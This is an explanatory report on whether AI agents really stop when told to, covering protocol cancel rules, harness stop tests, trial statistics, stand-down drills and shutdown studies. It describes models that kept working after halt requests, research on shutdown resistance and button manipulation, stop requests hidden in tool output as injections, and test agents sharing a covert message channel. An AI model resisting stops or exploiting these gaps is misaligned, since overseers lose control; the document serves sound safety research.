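| Effects | No new model request, tool call or effect follows the stop | The harness, its processes and the outside services |
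| Deployment | Every agent, helper, schedule and credential stands down | The whole running system |

Anyone who can exchange messages with a server can test its messages and states. To test for effects, a tester must be able to observe the tools and the services they call. To test a deployment, everyone who runs part of it must cooperate, which for the retailer would include the payments company.

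An agent can pass tests of its messages and states while its work carries on. Suppose a tester sends the payments company's server a cancel request for order 58:

1. At 02:05:06 the server returns a correctly formed acknowledgement, so the message test passes.
2. At 02:05:10 the task's status changes from "working" to "cancelled" and stays there, so the state test passes.
3. At 02:05:12 the worker, which never read the request, sends the refund, so the effects test fails.

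A server that had really stopped could have sent the same messages. The difference appears only in the payment service's log. MCP's official C# toolkit, described earlier, can produce this sequence if a tool ignores the stop signal. Khan's four-clause contract avoids the problem because every stop is judged at the commit point.

A formal test suite can check that software returns a "halt" decision without checking that the agent stops. ACGP is an early-stage protocol in which supervising software scores an agent's conduct and returns a decision such as "ok", "block" or "halt". One test in ACGP's *Conformance* (2026) gives the software an excellent score of 0.95 together with an alarm for leaked secrets, and the software passes if it returns "halt". The test is useful because a good average could otherwise hide the leak. But it only compares the returned decision with the expected one, so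 the software can pass without any running work ending.

ACGP places the kill switch in a stricter "Safety-Critical" profile, and its March 2026 version doesn't allow anyone to claim conformance with that profile. A product can therefore pass all the required tests and advertise its conformance without showing that it has a working kill switch.

### What a test can demand of a weak promise

A protocol's test suite can fail an implementation only for breaking the protocol's rules. Most of the rules about cancelling either recommend a stop or require only a reply, so a suite based on those rules can't fail an implementation just for not stopping.

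| Protocol | Rule on cancelling | Grounds for failing an implementation | What the test has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Tasks | The server must acknowledge the request but need not stop | No acknowledgement of a valid request | An acknowledgement, after which the work runs to completion |
| MCP, ordinary call | The server should stop | None that concern stopping | Work that continues |
| A2A | The server attempts to cancel, and returns an error if the task has already finished | No error for a finished task | A task that carries on after the request |
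| Agent Client Protocol | The agent must answer "cancelled" once it has aborted its work | No such answer, or more work after it | A slow stop |

Under the MCP Tasks rule, the tester would have no grounds for complaint about a server that never acted on a cancel request.

A test suite can still report how the server behaved. Where a specification uses SHOULD, the suite can give a warning instead of a failure and let the developer explain. A buyer would learn a great deal from a result such as "Stopped 0 of 20 tasks after a cancel request", even if the server had broken no rule.

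A cancel test needs a task that is still running when the request arrives, and a tester who knows nothing about a server can't be sure of starting one. The developer could supply a test tool that writes a number to a log every second for a minute. If numbers keep appearing in the log after the cancel request, the tool hasn't stopped.

The retailer can ask for more than the protocol requires. Its contract with the payments company could require each task either to stop within 30 seconds or to report that it can't. It could also require a list of tools that can't be interrupted, which testers could compare with what the tools do. ACGP has a similarly useful rule that anyone claiming conformance must publish the known limitations, the test suite's version and the date of the run. A failure involving a core safety violation suspends the claim immediately, while the claimant has 30 days to fix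 a missing feature.

### A stop test step by step

Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions includes a stop test at the level of effects. It starts from five requirements:

- After the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and no request goes to the model.
- The harness withdraws every open approval request.
- Helpers stop, and report who stopped them.
- The model later receives only true information about what happened.
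- The program exits with the correct code after running its closing hooks. A hook is a program that the user has set to run at a fixed point, such as before a tool call or at the end of a session.

The tester replaces the model with a scripted provider, a small program that returns prepared replies. It can also hold a reply open to keep the harness at a chosen point for as long as the tester needs. For the refund agent, the script might request a refund for order 58, then one for order 59.

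The tester then sends a stop at each of six phases. Joshi lists the phases, and the table applies them to the refund run.

| Phase | Situation when the stop arrives | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | The harness has prepared a prompt but not sent it | The prompt goes out anyway |
| During a reply | Half of the call for order 59 has arrived | The harness runs the call |
| Approval open | A large refund is waiting for a decision | A late click on "Allow" issues the refund |
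| Slow hook | A program is checking the amount before the tool starts | The check finishes and the tool starts |
| During a tool | The refund command is running | The command carries on |
| Retry wait | The model's provider was busy, and the harness will try again shortly | The harness treats the stop as another failure and switches to a backup model |

After each stop, the tester looks for new requests, new tool runs and child processes that are still alive. The stop and the requests need sequence numbers, because the log can give both the same millisecond timestamp, and then nobody can tell which came first. If the stop is event 41, a new model request logged as event 42 is a failure.

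The tester also reads the record that the model will receive when work resumes. The record has to distinguish between calls that never started, calls that started but didn't finish, and calls that a person refused. Joshi describes a harness fault in which the stop closes an approval request and the model later receives "denied, do not retry". The refund agent might then tell a customer that the retailer had refused a refund when nobody had made a decision.

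The retailer would need to add a stand-in for the payment service that logs each refund it receives. This would reveal a tool running on a thread inside the harness or a refund waiting in another company's queue, neither of which a search for child processes would find. The tester also has to keep watching for longer than the slowest tool takes. In 15 of 88 runs of Joshi's harness, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited, but nobody measured how long they lasted.

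The tester also has to check the test itself. Joshi plants one-line mistakes in a throwaway copy of the harness and checks whether the tests fail. Three planted changes to the program that runs the agent loop caused 35, 8 and 16 of about 40 recorded situations to fail. For a stop test, an obvious mistake to plant is removing the check before each tool start, and if the test still passes with that check removed, it wasn't testing the stop.

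Planted mistakes also reveal missing scenarios, as does checking which parts of the code the tests reach. The function that runs a turn in Joshi's harness has 62 exits. The full set of tests reached all of them, but one group of 65 scenarios reached only 16. A tester who relied on that group would have had many passing tests but no information about the other 46 exits.

### A harness that passed some stop tests and failed others

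Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to this harness. Eleven items held, five went untested, and 14 failed, including the stop item.

The scripted tests for the first three requirements had passed, but the harness failed when Joshi ran it in one-shot mode, in which it takes one prompt, prints a result and exits. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a command, the harness reported the command as aborted, but the command ran to the end.

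The harness met the requirement about new work even in these runs. No model request followed the stop, and the rule forbids only starting tools, but this one had already started. The harness failed because its record was false and it exited with the success code. If the specification had required only "no new tool calls", a stop that left the command running would have passed.

In this mode, a forced stop worked better than the polite stop, which left a command running and a false record behind. When Joshi killed the harness during a 30-second command, the command ended with it in all three runs, and on resuming, the model received a note that the outcome was unknown. A time limit also failed in a single run. The harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command still completed its side effect and kept the turn from ending until 45 seconds had passed.

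The score of 11 out of 30 is weak evidence about other harnesses. One person built the product, wrote the checklist and did the scoring. A single counterexample was enough to fail an item, and most scenarios ran once, in one mode. The scripts and scenarios are unpublished, so nobody else can repeat the tests. But the stop failure is credible, because it occurred in all three runs and a builder has little reason to invent a fault in their own product.

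### How much a clean record proves

Some stop faults are races, which appear only when two events happen in a particular order. A race may not appear in every run, so testers repeat the test. Joshi repeats the open-approval and slow-hook phases 30 times each.

If a fault appears with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Thirty trials have a 96% chance of catching a fault that occurs one time in ten, but only a 26% chance of catching one that occurs one time in a hundred.

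A buyer usually has a record of tests that all passed and wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which all n tests would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n once n is above about 30.

| Clean trials | Chance of catching a one-in-ten fault | Chance of catching a one-in-a-hundred fault | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
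|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 120 | Over 99.9% | 70% | 2.5% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Whether 2.5% is acceptable depends on how often people press Stop. In logs of one person's use over about three weeks, Joshi counted 40 turns that the person stopped and 320 that completed. At a failure rate of 2.5%, one of those 40 stops would fail on average. A product that passed all 120 trials could therefore still fail to stop for this user about once every three weeks.

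Adding up trials from different phases can also mislead. If the retailer runs 30 clean trials at each of four phases, the 2.5% limit for all 120 applies only to stops spread evenly over those phases. The limit for any single phase is still 9.5%. If the operator nearly always presses Stop while a refund tool is running, the 90 trials from the other phases add very little evidence about those stops.

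Repetition is also a poor way to find very narrow races. Suppose a fault appears only when the stop lands in the five milliseconds between the harness's last check and the start of the tool. If each step takes ten seconds, a randomly timed stop has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting that gap, and 30 repeats have about a 1.5% chance of finding the fault. A tester who can hold the harness inside the gap will find it on the first try. Some of Joshi's tests control timing by holding back a reply until a named event occurs instead of waiting for a fixed time. But a tester can do this only for a gap that somebody has thought of, so random repetition is still useful for finding the others.

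Running 3,000 trials of a 30-second command one after another would take 25 hours. Testers can shorten this by replacing the computer's clock with a fake one that makes minutes of waiting pass in milliseconds. But a fake clock can hide a real wait, which Joshi gives as one reason that tests passed while the installed application was wrong.

One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and no cause was found. Passing a rerun would not show that the fault is gone, because a test that fails one time in ten will pass the next run 90% of the time. One failure in ten independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so ten runs are too few to judge how serious the fault is. The test itself may be at fault, but until somebody finds the cause, the developer can't claim that the stop always works.

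### Grading the emergency stop in released agents

A buyer who can't test every harness might look for a published grade. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, propose one for released versions of agents. It covers 40 capabilities, each rated from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and places the release on one of eight levels, from zero to seven stripes. Two of the capabilities concern stopping:

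- "Runs interruptible" means that someone can pause or stop a run from outside.
- "Emergency stop" means that a person can quickly halt the agent's activity, and that "halting actually stops the ongoing work".

Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agent repositories.

| Capability | Adequate or better | Lower | Unassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs interruptible | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Emergency stop | 13 | 10 | 7 |

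Most of these agents seem to have some way to interrupt a run, but far fewer have a convincing emergency stop. Language models produced these ratings by reading the code and documentation, without testing any stops. The 13 agents have files that describe an adequate stop, but that doesn't establish that the stop works, as the one-shot runs of Joshi's harness showed.

The ratings also depend on which files the language models read. When a new panel judged the same evidence, 27 of the 30 agents received the same overall level, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of files changed as well.

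The definition of an emergency stop is good, but the scheme gives developers little reason to meet it. From three stripes upwards, an agent must demonstrate certain safety behaviours in actual runs, but the emergency stop isn't one of them. It is also one of the "emerging" capabilities, which count only when they raise the score. An agent with no emergency stop could therefore reach seven stripes. The next version of the method will count some of these capabilities in the normal way, but not the emergency stop.

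The closest thing to honouring a stop that an agent does have to demonstrate is ending a run when it reaches a limit on steps, time or spending. Testers start runs that would otherwise never end, for example by giving the agent a tool that always fails, and check that the limit ends each one. They run every scenario at least five times, but by the arithmetic above, five passes in one scenario don't rule out a failure rate of 45%. An automatic limit also can't replace a person's ability to stop the agent, because the refund agent could issue hundreds of wrong refunds without coming near its limit.

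Other parts of the scheme would suit a stop test. The top level requires testing by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor. Some of the tests use cases that the developer hasn't seen, which makes it harder to build an agent that passes the test but fails elsewhere.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing the whole system with a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to all systems and ceased all activity. The article is aimed particularly at national security and critical infrastructure organisations, which it argues should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will stop when told to.

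A drill needs both checks because an idle agent may only be waiting for a reply and still hold a working payment key. A cancel call that leaves the key in place would fail the drill, so passing requires more than the cancel call of any protocol described earlier.

For the retailer, a drill might go like this:

1. Staff run the refund agent, the email helper, the fraud check and the scheduled retry job together, on a copy of the system with test accounts.
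2. Someone presses Stop at a random moment while refunds are in progress.
3. A tester tries a harmless request with each credential that the agents held. Every request should fail.
4. The tester watches the processes, queues and outside services until every timer and scheduled job is past its time.
5. Staff compare the payment service's records with the agents' own reports.

Watching for a long time after the stop matters because an agent with work scheduled for later can look as if it has stopped. If the operator presses Stop at 2 a.m. and the drill ends at 2:10, nobody will see a job scheduled for 3 a.m. start paying refunds again.

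Homeland Security Newswire insists that agents face the drill as a team, citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The message board described earlier carried more than 70,000 messages and files between roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents that were meant to work separately. A test of any one agent could have missed that channel. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary products behave, but that doesn't weaken the case for team drills, because agents in any product may have untested ways to reach each other.

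The demand that a buyer be "sure" before granting access is harder to meet. No number of passed drills can prove that the failure rate is zero, so a buyer has to decide what rate is acceptable given the damage the agent could do. Testing whether an agent loses access also requires giving it access first, so the early drills have to take place on a copy of the system, where a pass is weaker evidence about the real one.

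### What a pass leaves open

A pass applies to the version tested. Naik and colleagues let a result lapse with each release, and any rating based on runs with a particular model service lapses when that service changes. ACGP calls for new tests after relevant minor or major version changes but not after a patch, the smallest kind of update, and its sample report is valid for a year. Naik and colleagues' stricter rule is safer for a stop, since a small change to one tool can affect whether a cancellation reaches it.

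A pass also covers only the tools and modes that the testers used. Joshi's harness can run the same engine directly or through a connection to a separate window, but the default tests covered only the direct mode. When Joshi compared the two modes, 32 recorded results and six test files for the connected mode had been failing unnoticed, while every test that ran was passing. Similarly, if only two of an agent's 40 tools have a stop test, a pass doesn't show that the other 38 honour a stop.

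Heavy load can delay a stop. Suppose a worker issues a refund every six seconds and reads its instructions from a queue at two messages a second. On a quiet test machine, the cancel request is first in the queue and works almost immediately. With 200 messages ahead of it, the request takes 100 seconds to reach the worker, which issues about 16 more refunds in that time. Joshi suggests delivering a stop ahead of the queue, which would avoid this delay, but a test on an idle machine can't show whether the developer has done so.

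A model may also behave better when the situation looks like a test. A test with a scripted provider avoids this problem because it involves no model, but for the same reason it can't show how a real model would respond to an instruction to stop. If the stop depends on the model's choice, a pass in an obviously artificial test may not carry over to a real emergency. A stop that acts on the harness or the credentials is less exposed to this problem, though a model might search harder for a way around the stop if the test looked like real work.

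The usual reply is that organisations can narrow all these gaps by repeating the drills unannounced. They can run one after each release, at the busiest hour, and with every agent and tool in use. If the stop arrives during real work and through the usual call, little in the model's input distinguishes the drill from a real stop. The operators don't know either, so a drill at 2 a.m. would also show whether they can find the right button.

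This is a good reply, but there will be few drills. After a year of monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. After a year of weekly ones, it could be as high as 5.6%. Both figures assume that the system stayed the same all year, which won't be true if the drills were run because of a series of new releases. Each drill on real work also delays customers' refunds and leaves staff with half-finished payments to check.

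Ordinary stops could supply many more trials. A hundred people who pressed Stop as often as the user in Joshi's logs would produce about 4,000 stops in three weeks. If all of them succeeded, that would be enough to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The harness would have to check for live processes and late effects a minute or so after each stop, rather than rely on its own "stopped" message. Most of these stops would probably involve one agent on a lightly loaded system, so the retailer could reserve its planned drills for the full team of agents at the busiest time of night.

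## Whether models obey a request to stop, and why they might not

Suppose the payments company notices the wrong refunds before the retailer does. It can't press the retailer's Stop button. It could block the retailer's key, but staff may need that key for refunds they issue by hand. A gentler option is to add a sentence to its next reply asking the agent to stop. The harness passes this text to the model with the rest of the tool's output, and whether the agent stops then depends on how the model responds.

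The retailer's own operator relies on the same decision if they can reach a running agent only by typing a message into its conversation.

### A standard notice for agents

In June 2026 Munirathinam proposed a standard form for such requests, called the Recuse Signal. It has one line in a fixed format, which software can recognise, followed by a notice in plain English. A server sends it through a channel it already uses, such as a login greeting, a database notice or a header on a web reply. The first line carries one of four instructions:

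- "Deny" asks an agent to leave before it starts work.
- "Throttle" asks it to slow down.
- "Warn" asks it to acknowledge the notice and carry on.
- "Halt" asks an agent that is already working to stop.

Under the rules for "halt", unfinished work is not a reason to continue, and the halt takes priority over the agent's own plan. The signal can include a reason, such as an exceeded budget or a suspected break-in, and an identifier that lets staff match the request with the agent's report.

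The signal is modelled on robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated visitors to keep away from certain pages. Agents can ignore it, just as visitors can ignore robots.txt, so Munirathinam presents the signal as a way to reach agents that would comply if asked, not as a security measure. Its usefulness depends on how many agents comply.

### Leaving when told to

Munirathinam first tested "deny". Each model had to log in to a server and check its free disk space. The task was harmless and the credentials worked, so the notice was the only reason to leave.

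| Model | Left without trying a command |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |

A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, registered the notice in only three of its 20 trials and didn't leave in any of them. In most of the other trials, it produced garbled output and never reached the server, so they show little about whether it would comply. Without a notice, the five models completed the task in 98 of 100 trials.

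The models could tell the instructions apart. None left in the 176 trials where they saw "throttle" or "warn". But they didn't slow down for "throttle", and in 100 trials with "warn" no model mentioned the warning to its operator.

An operator's instructions can outweigh the notice. In a smaller test, GPT-4o left in all five trials when given only the task, but went ahead in four of five when its instructions added that the server's owner had authorised the check. Claude Code left in both of its trials despite the same claim of authorisation, reasoning that the server's own notice carried more weight than a claim in its prompt. Going ahead is right if the claim is true but wrong if an attacker wrote it, and neither model could check.

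### Stopping partway through a task

To test "halt", Munirathinam gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a longer job, a health check covering a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, the test program either added the halt text to the command's output or put it in the conversation as a message. A run counted as stopped only if the model issued no further commands.

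| Where the halt appeared | Model mentioned it | Model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the halt notice appeared in the output, they used the figures they needed and ignored the notice. When it appeared in the conversation, they finished the job and then reported that someone had asked them to stop.

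Failing to notice a message is different from resisting it and has a different remedy. A developer can program the harness to recognise the signal's first line and move it into the conversation. If the model reads the message and carries on anyway, the developer has to change the model's training or make the harness end the loop itself, which Munirathinam also tried.

Continuing was a failure under the rules for "halt", though the models may have been finishing the task more than defying the request. Only a few harmless commands remained, and a person might finish those too. But in the retailer's case, 2.5 more actions could mean two or three more wrong payments. The test doesn't show whether the models would have stopped if the remaining steps had been harmful.

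With the same setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a halt in the command's output in 19 of 20 runs and stopped in 16 (80%), while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. On a second, simulated task, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in eight of their 100. The 23% therefore depends heavily on which models Munirathinam included.

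Most of these models are old. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 80% runs from 56% to 94%. None of these figures is a good estimate for an agent a company would install today.

A model can also be willing to change course but fail to do it properly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models partway through 165 web tasks with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached the right result in about 55% of the tasks, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, in 23%. Some of the failures were due to the difficulty of the tasks. None of the messages asked the agent to stop, so the result is more relevant to an operator who types "leave out order 61" than to one who wants to end the whole run.

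A message may have to wait for the model to finish its reply, as well as for a running command to finish. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested models by inserting new information while they were still reasoning, and their performance often dropped sharply. The tests covered only models with downloadable weights, because the commercial services didn't let anyone add text in the middle of a model's reasoning. With such a service, a typed "stop" has no effect until the current reply is complete, unless the harness abandons the request.

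### Newer models and signed requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger test on more recent models. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop and noted how the model responded. They tested seven models on every combination of 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points, making 63,000 tests in all. The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

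Each request carried a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model's instructions identified the operator's key, and the model could ask the test program to check the signature. The model could then stop, postpone stopping or refuse to stop.

The models postponed, refused or carried on working in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to stop in about 0.3% of tests or fewer on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, failed in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. So a retailer can't assume that a model that stops reliably while fixing software will also stop while issuing refunds.

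These percentages leave out replies that contained neither a valid stop nor any further work. For example, Fable 5 scored 0% on Terminal-Bench, but 6% of its replies there were of this kind. Such a reply would end the run in a harness that stops when a reply has no tool calls, but might not in one that waits for a formal stop command.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier sent the same six requests as unsigned plain text. They also hid one request in files and query results that the agent read while working, as an attacker might. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench. The two sets of runs treat unclear replies differently, so the first two columns count every reply without a valid stop.

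| Model | No valid stop, signed request | No valid stop, plain text | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |

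The models should not have stopped for the hidden requests. If any text could stop the refund agent, a customer could write "emergency halt" in the comments on a return form and delay everyone else's refunds. Refusing an unauthorised stop can therefore be correct, and a test that counts every refusal as resistance would give the best score to the model that is easiest to fool. When requests were sent as plain text, the models that most readily obeyed genuine ones were mostly also the easiest to fool.

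The signature check reduced failures to stop for every model except DeepSeek. A fifth of DeepSeek's replies to signed requests were unclear, possibly because of the extra commands. All the signed requests were genuine, so the test doesn't show whether a model would use the check to reject a forgery. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped almost every time on Terminal-Bench but obtained a verified signature in only 7% of its tests, and the check gives little protection when a model doesn't use it.

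The wording of unsigned stop requests made a large difference. On Terminal-Bench, the models failed to stop in 3% of tests when the message said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, and in 31% when it began by saying that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, although this message also told them to terminate immediately. Fable 5's failure rate rose from 4% to 70%. Kimi K3 wrote in response to one such message that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. An operator who types a stop request should therefore say that a person has ordered it and avoid anything that sounds like a deadline. However, an attacker can copy this wording, as the hidden requests did.

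Some models continued even after the test program had confirmed the signature, and 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after such a confirmation. Many of these failures were mistakes about the commands. When the request was simply "Stop now, please", the model accepted the stop but chose the command for postponing it in 46% of the failures that could be classified. The agent would still be running, but clearer commands might be enough to fix this.

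Models from one developer can also differ. In a separate test that gave 19 models a plain request to stop, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 stopped in all 50 tasks, but its Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of them. Small differences in this test mean little, because results vary between runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 8% of these tasks, but in 18% when Biyani and colleagues used the same request on the same benchmark in another set of runs.

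### Why an agent might keep going

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models would interfere with a shutdown to finish their work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attribute this to ambiguous instructions rather than a wish to survive. They stopped the interference in their own tests by making the instructions clearer, but don't claim this would work everywhere.

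The theoretical argument for expecting resistance doesn't require a wish to survive either:

1. In training, developers reward an agent for finishing tasks.
2. An agent that somebody stops partway doesn't finish, so it earns less.
3. A capable agent can foresee that a stop will prevent it from finishing.
4. Training for completion therefore favours behaviour that keeps the work going, such as ignoring a stop or preventing one.

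The second premise depends on how the developer gives out rewards. If training includes requests to stop, and obeying one is rewarded as much as finishing the task, the agent loses no reward by stopping. The conclusion also follows only if nothing else the agent has learned outweighs finishing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Carrying on may serve one goal and damage another, so the argument also needs a claim about how much weight each has.

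The third premise suggests that resistance should grow with capability. Biyani and colleagues' results don't follow that pattern, since GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had some of the lowest failure rates when requests were signed. A model that can foresee the effect of a stop may be able to resist it but still be unlikely to do so.

If a tendency to finish the task makes models fail to stop, failures should become more common towards the end. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But on Terminal-Bench the rate fell from 4.0% to 1.9%, mostly because Qwen often dismissed early requests as suspicious and did so less often later.

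The reasons models gave are similarly mixed. In 26% of the classifiable failures on SWE-chat, the model put the task ahead of the request, and in another 8% it said the work was nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason for just over half of the failures. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. Pressure to finish probably explains some failures, but doubts about who sent the request explain many others.

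### Agents that are still learning

An agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it could learn to avoid the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes in is then worth at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner still considers the outdoor work more important.

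The robot has treated the interruptions as part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid anyone who might interrupt it.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on a detail of its learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate how much future reward each action will bring. After each step, Q-learning updates its estimate as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. If a person forces the agent to stop, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate and can learn to avoid whatever led to the interruption, which Q-learning doesn't do. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions. They also fix Sarsa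 by having it update with an action the agent would have chosen itself.

The proof requires that interruptions leave the agent enough freedom to explore, so early in training some attempts to interrupt it must fail at random. The chance that an interruption works can then rise towards 100%.

This result is harder to apply to language models. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether "policy-search" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safe in the same way. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models by reward. The theory also covers interruptions that override the agent's behaviour, so it removes a reason for the agent to avoid the Stop button but doesn't show that a model will obey a written request.

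### When deferring is the better choice

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, the agent's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the refund agent is about to issue a batch of refunds. With probability 0.8 the amounts are right and the batch is worth +10 to the retailer. With probability 0.2 they are wrong and it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices compare as follows:

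- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Deferring to an overseer who never makes mistakes is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless overseer is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its action could turn out good or bad. This is because the overseer allows every good action and blocks every bad one.

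Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the batch is good or bad. A good batch then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. If the overseer is less reliable than that, the agent would serve the retailer better by acting without asking.

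With the same numbers, the agent should obey a stop once it arrives. If the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of a correct stop and a 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 chance of a mistaken one, so 69% of stops are correct. A stop therefore lowers the chance that the batch is fine from 80% to 31%, and carrying on after it is worth about 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 20 = −10.8.

A more confident agent has less reason to defer. If it puts the chance of a good batch at 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if e, the overseer's error rate, is below about 2%. This is true even if the agent's confidence is unjustified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and that one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

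They don't think an agent should defer to everyone. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't give a toddler passenger an off switch. Their model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the agent each have information the other lacks, which is common in practice. For example, an operator who sees only the night's total may stop a correct batch because the total looks high.

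The game's main weakness is its assumption that the agent wants what is best for the person and treats a stop as evidence of what that is. Training a model to finish tasks doesn't by itself produce such an agent. The person's decision is also the agent's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with other sources might disable the off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

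### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proves that these requirements are difficult to combine. The proofs assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects a better result from staying on, and will try to get it pressed if it expects a better result from shutting down.

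This complicates rewarding an agent for obeying a stop. Suppose the refund agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing the night's work. A reward of 9 for being stopped gives it a reason to avoid the operator, while a reward of 11 gives it a reason to issue a few strange refunds so that the operator presses the stop button. The two rewards have to match in every situation, including those where finishing is unusually easy or hard. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will also give up more to manipulate the button.

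Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the off-switch game. It also means that tampering would disobey someone, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to it.

This is a good reply for an agent that already cares about people's wishes, but part of the dispute is whether training reliably produces such an agent. Thorstad is also concerned with stops that would prevent a catastrophe, where a request is a very strong warning. Most stops in a business are more routine. The operator may only want to free up a server, and such a request gives the agent little evidence that its work is harmful.

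One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In one grid, the agent has two moves but can gain three more by reaching a button. An ordinary agent goes for the button if it can then collect more coins. An agent with the new training chooses the short run half the time, however many coins the longer run offers.

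Such an agent has no reason to resist a stop to gain time. Thorstad objects that the agent also gives up useful work, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. A refund agent trained this way might process half of a correct batch and then end the run, if it could end early. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would be to resist without the training.

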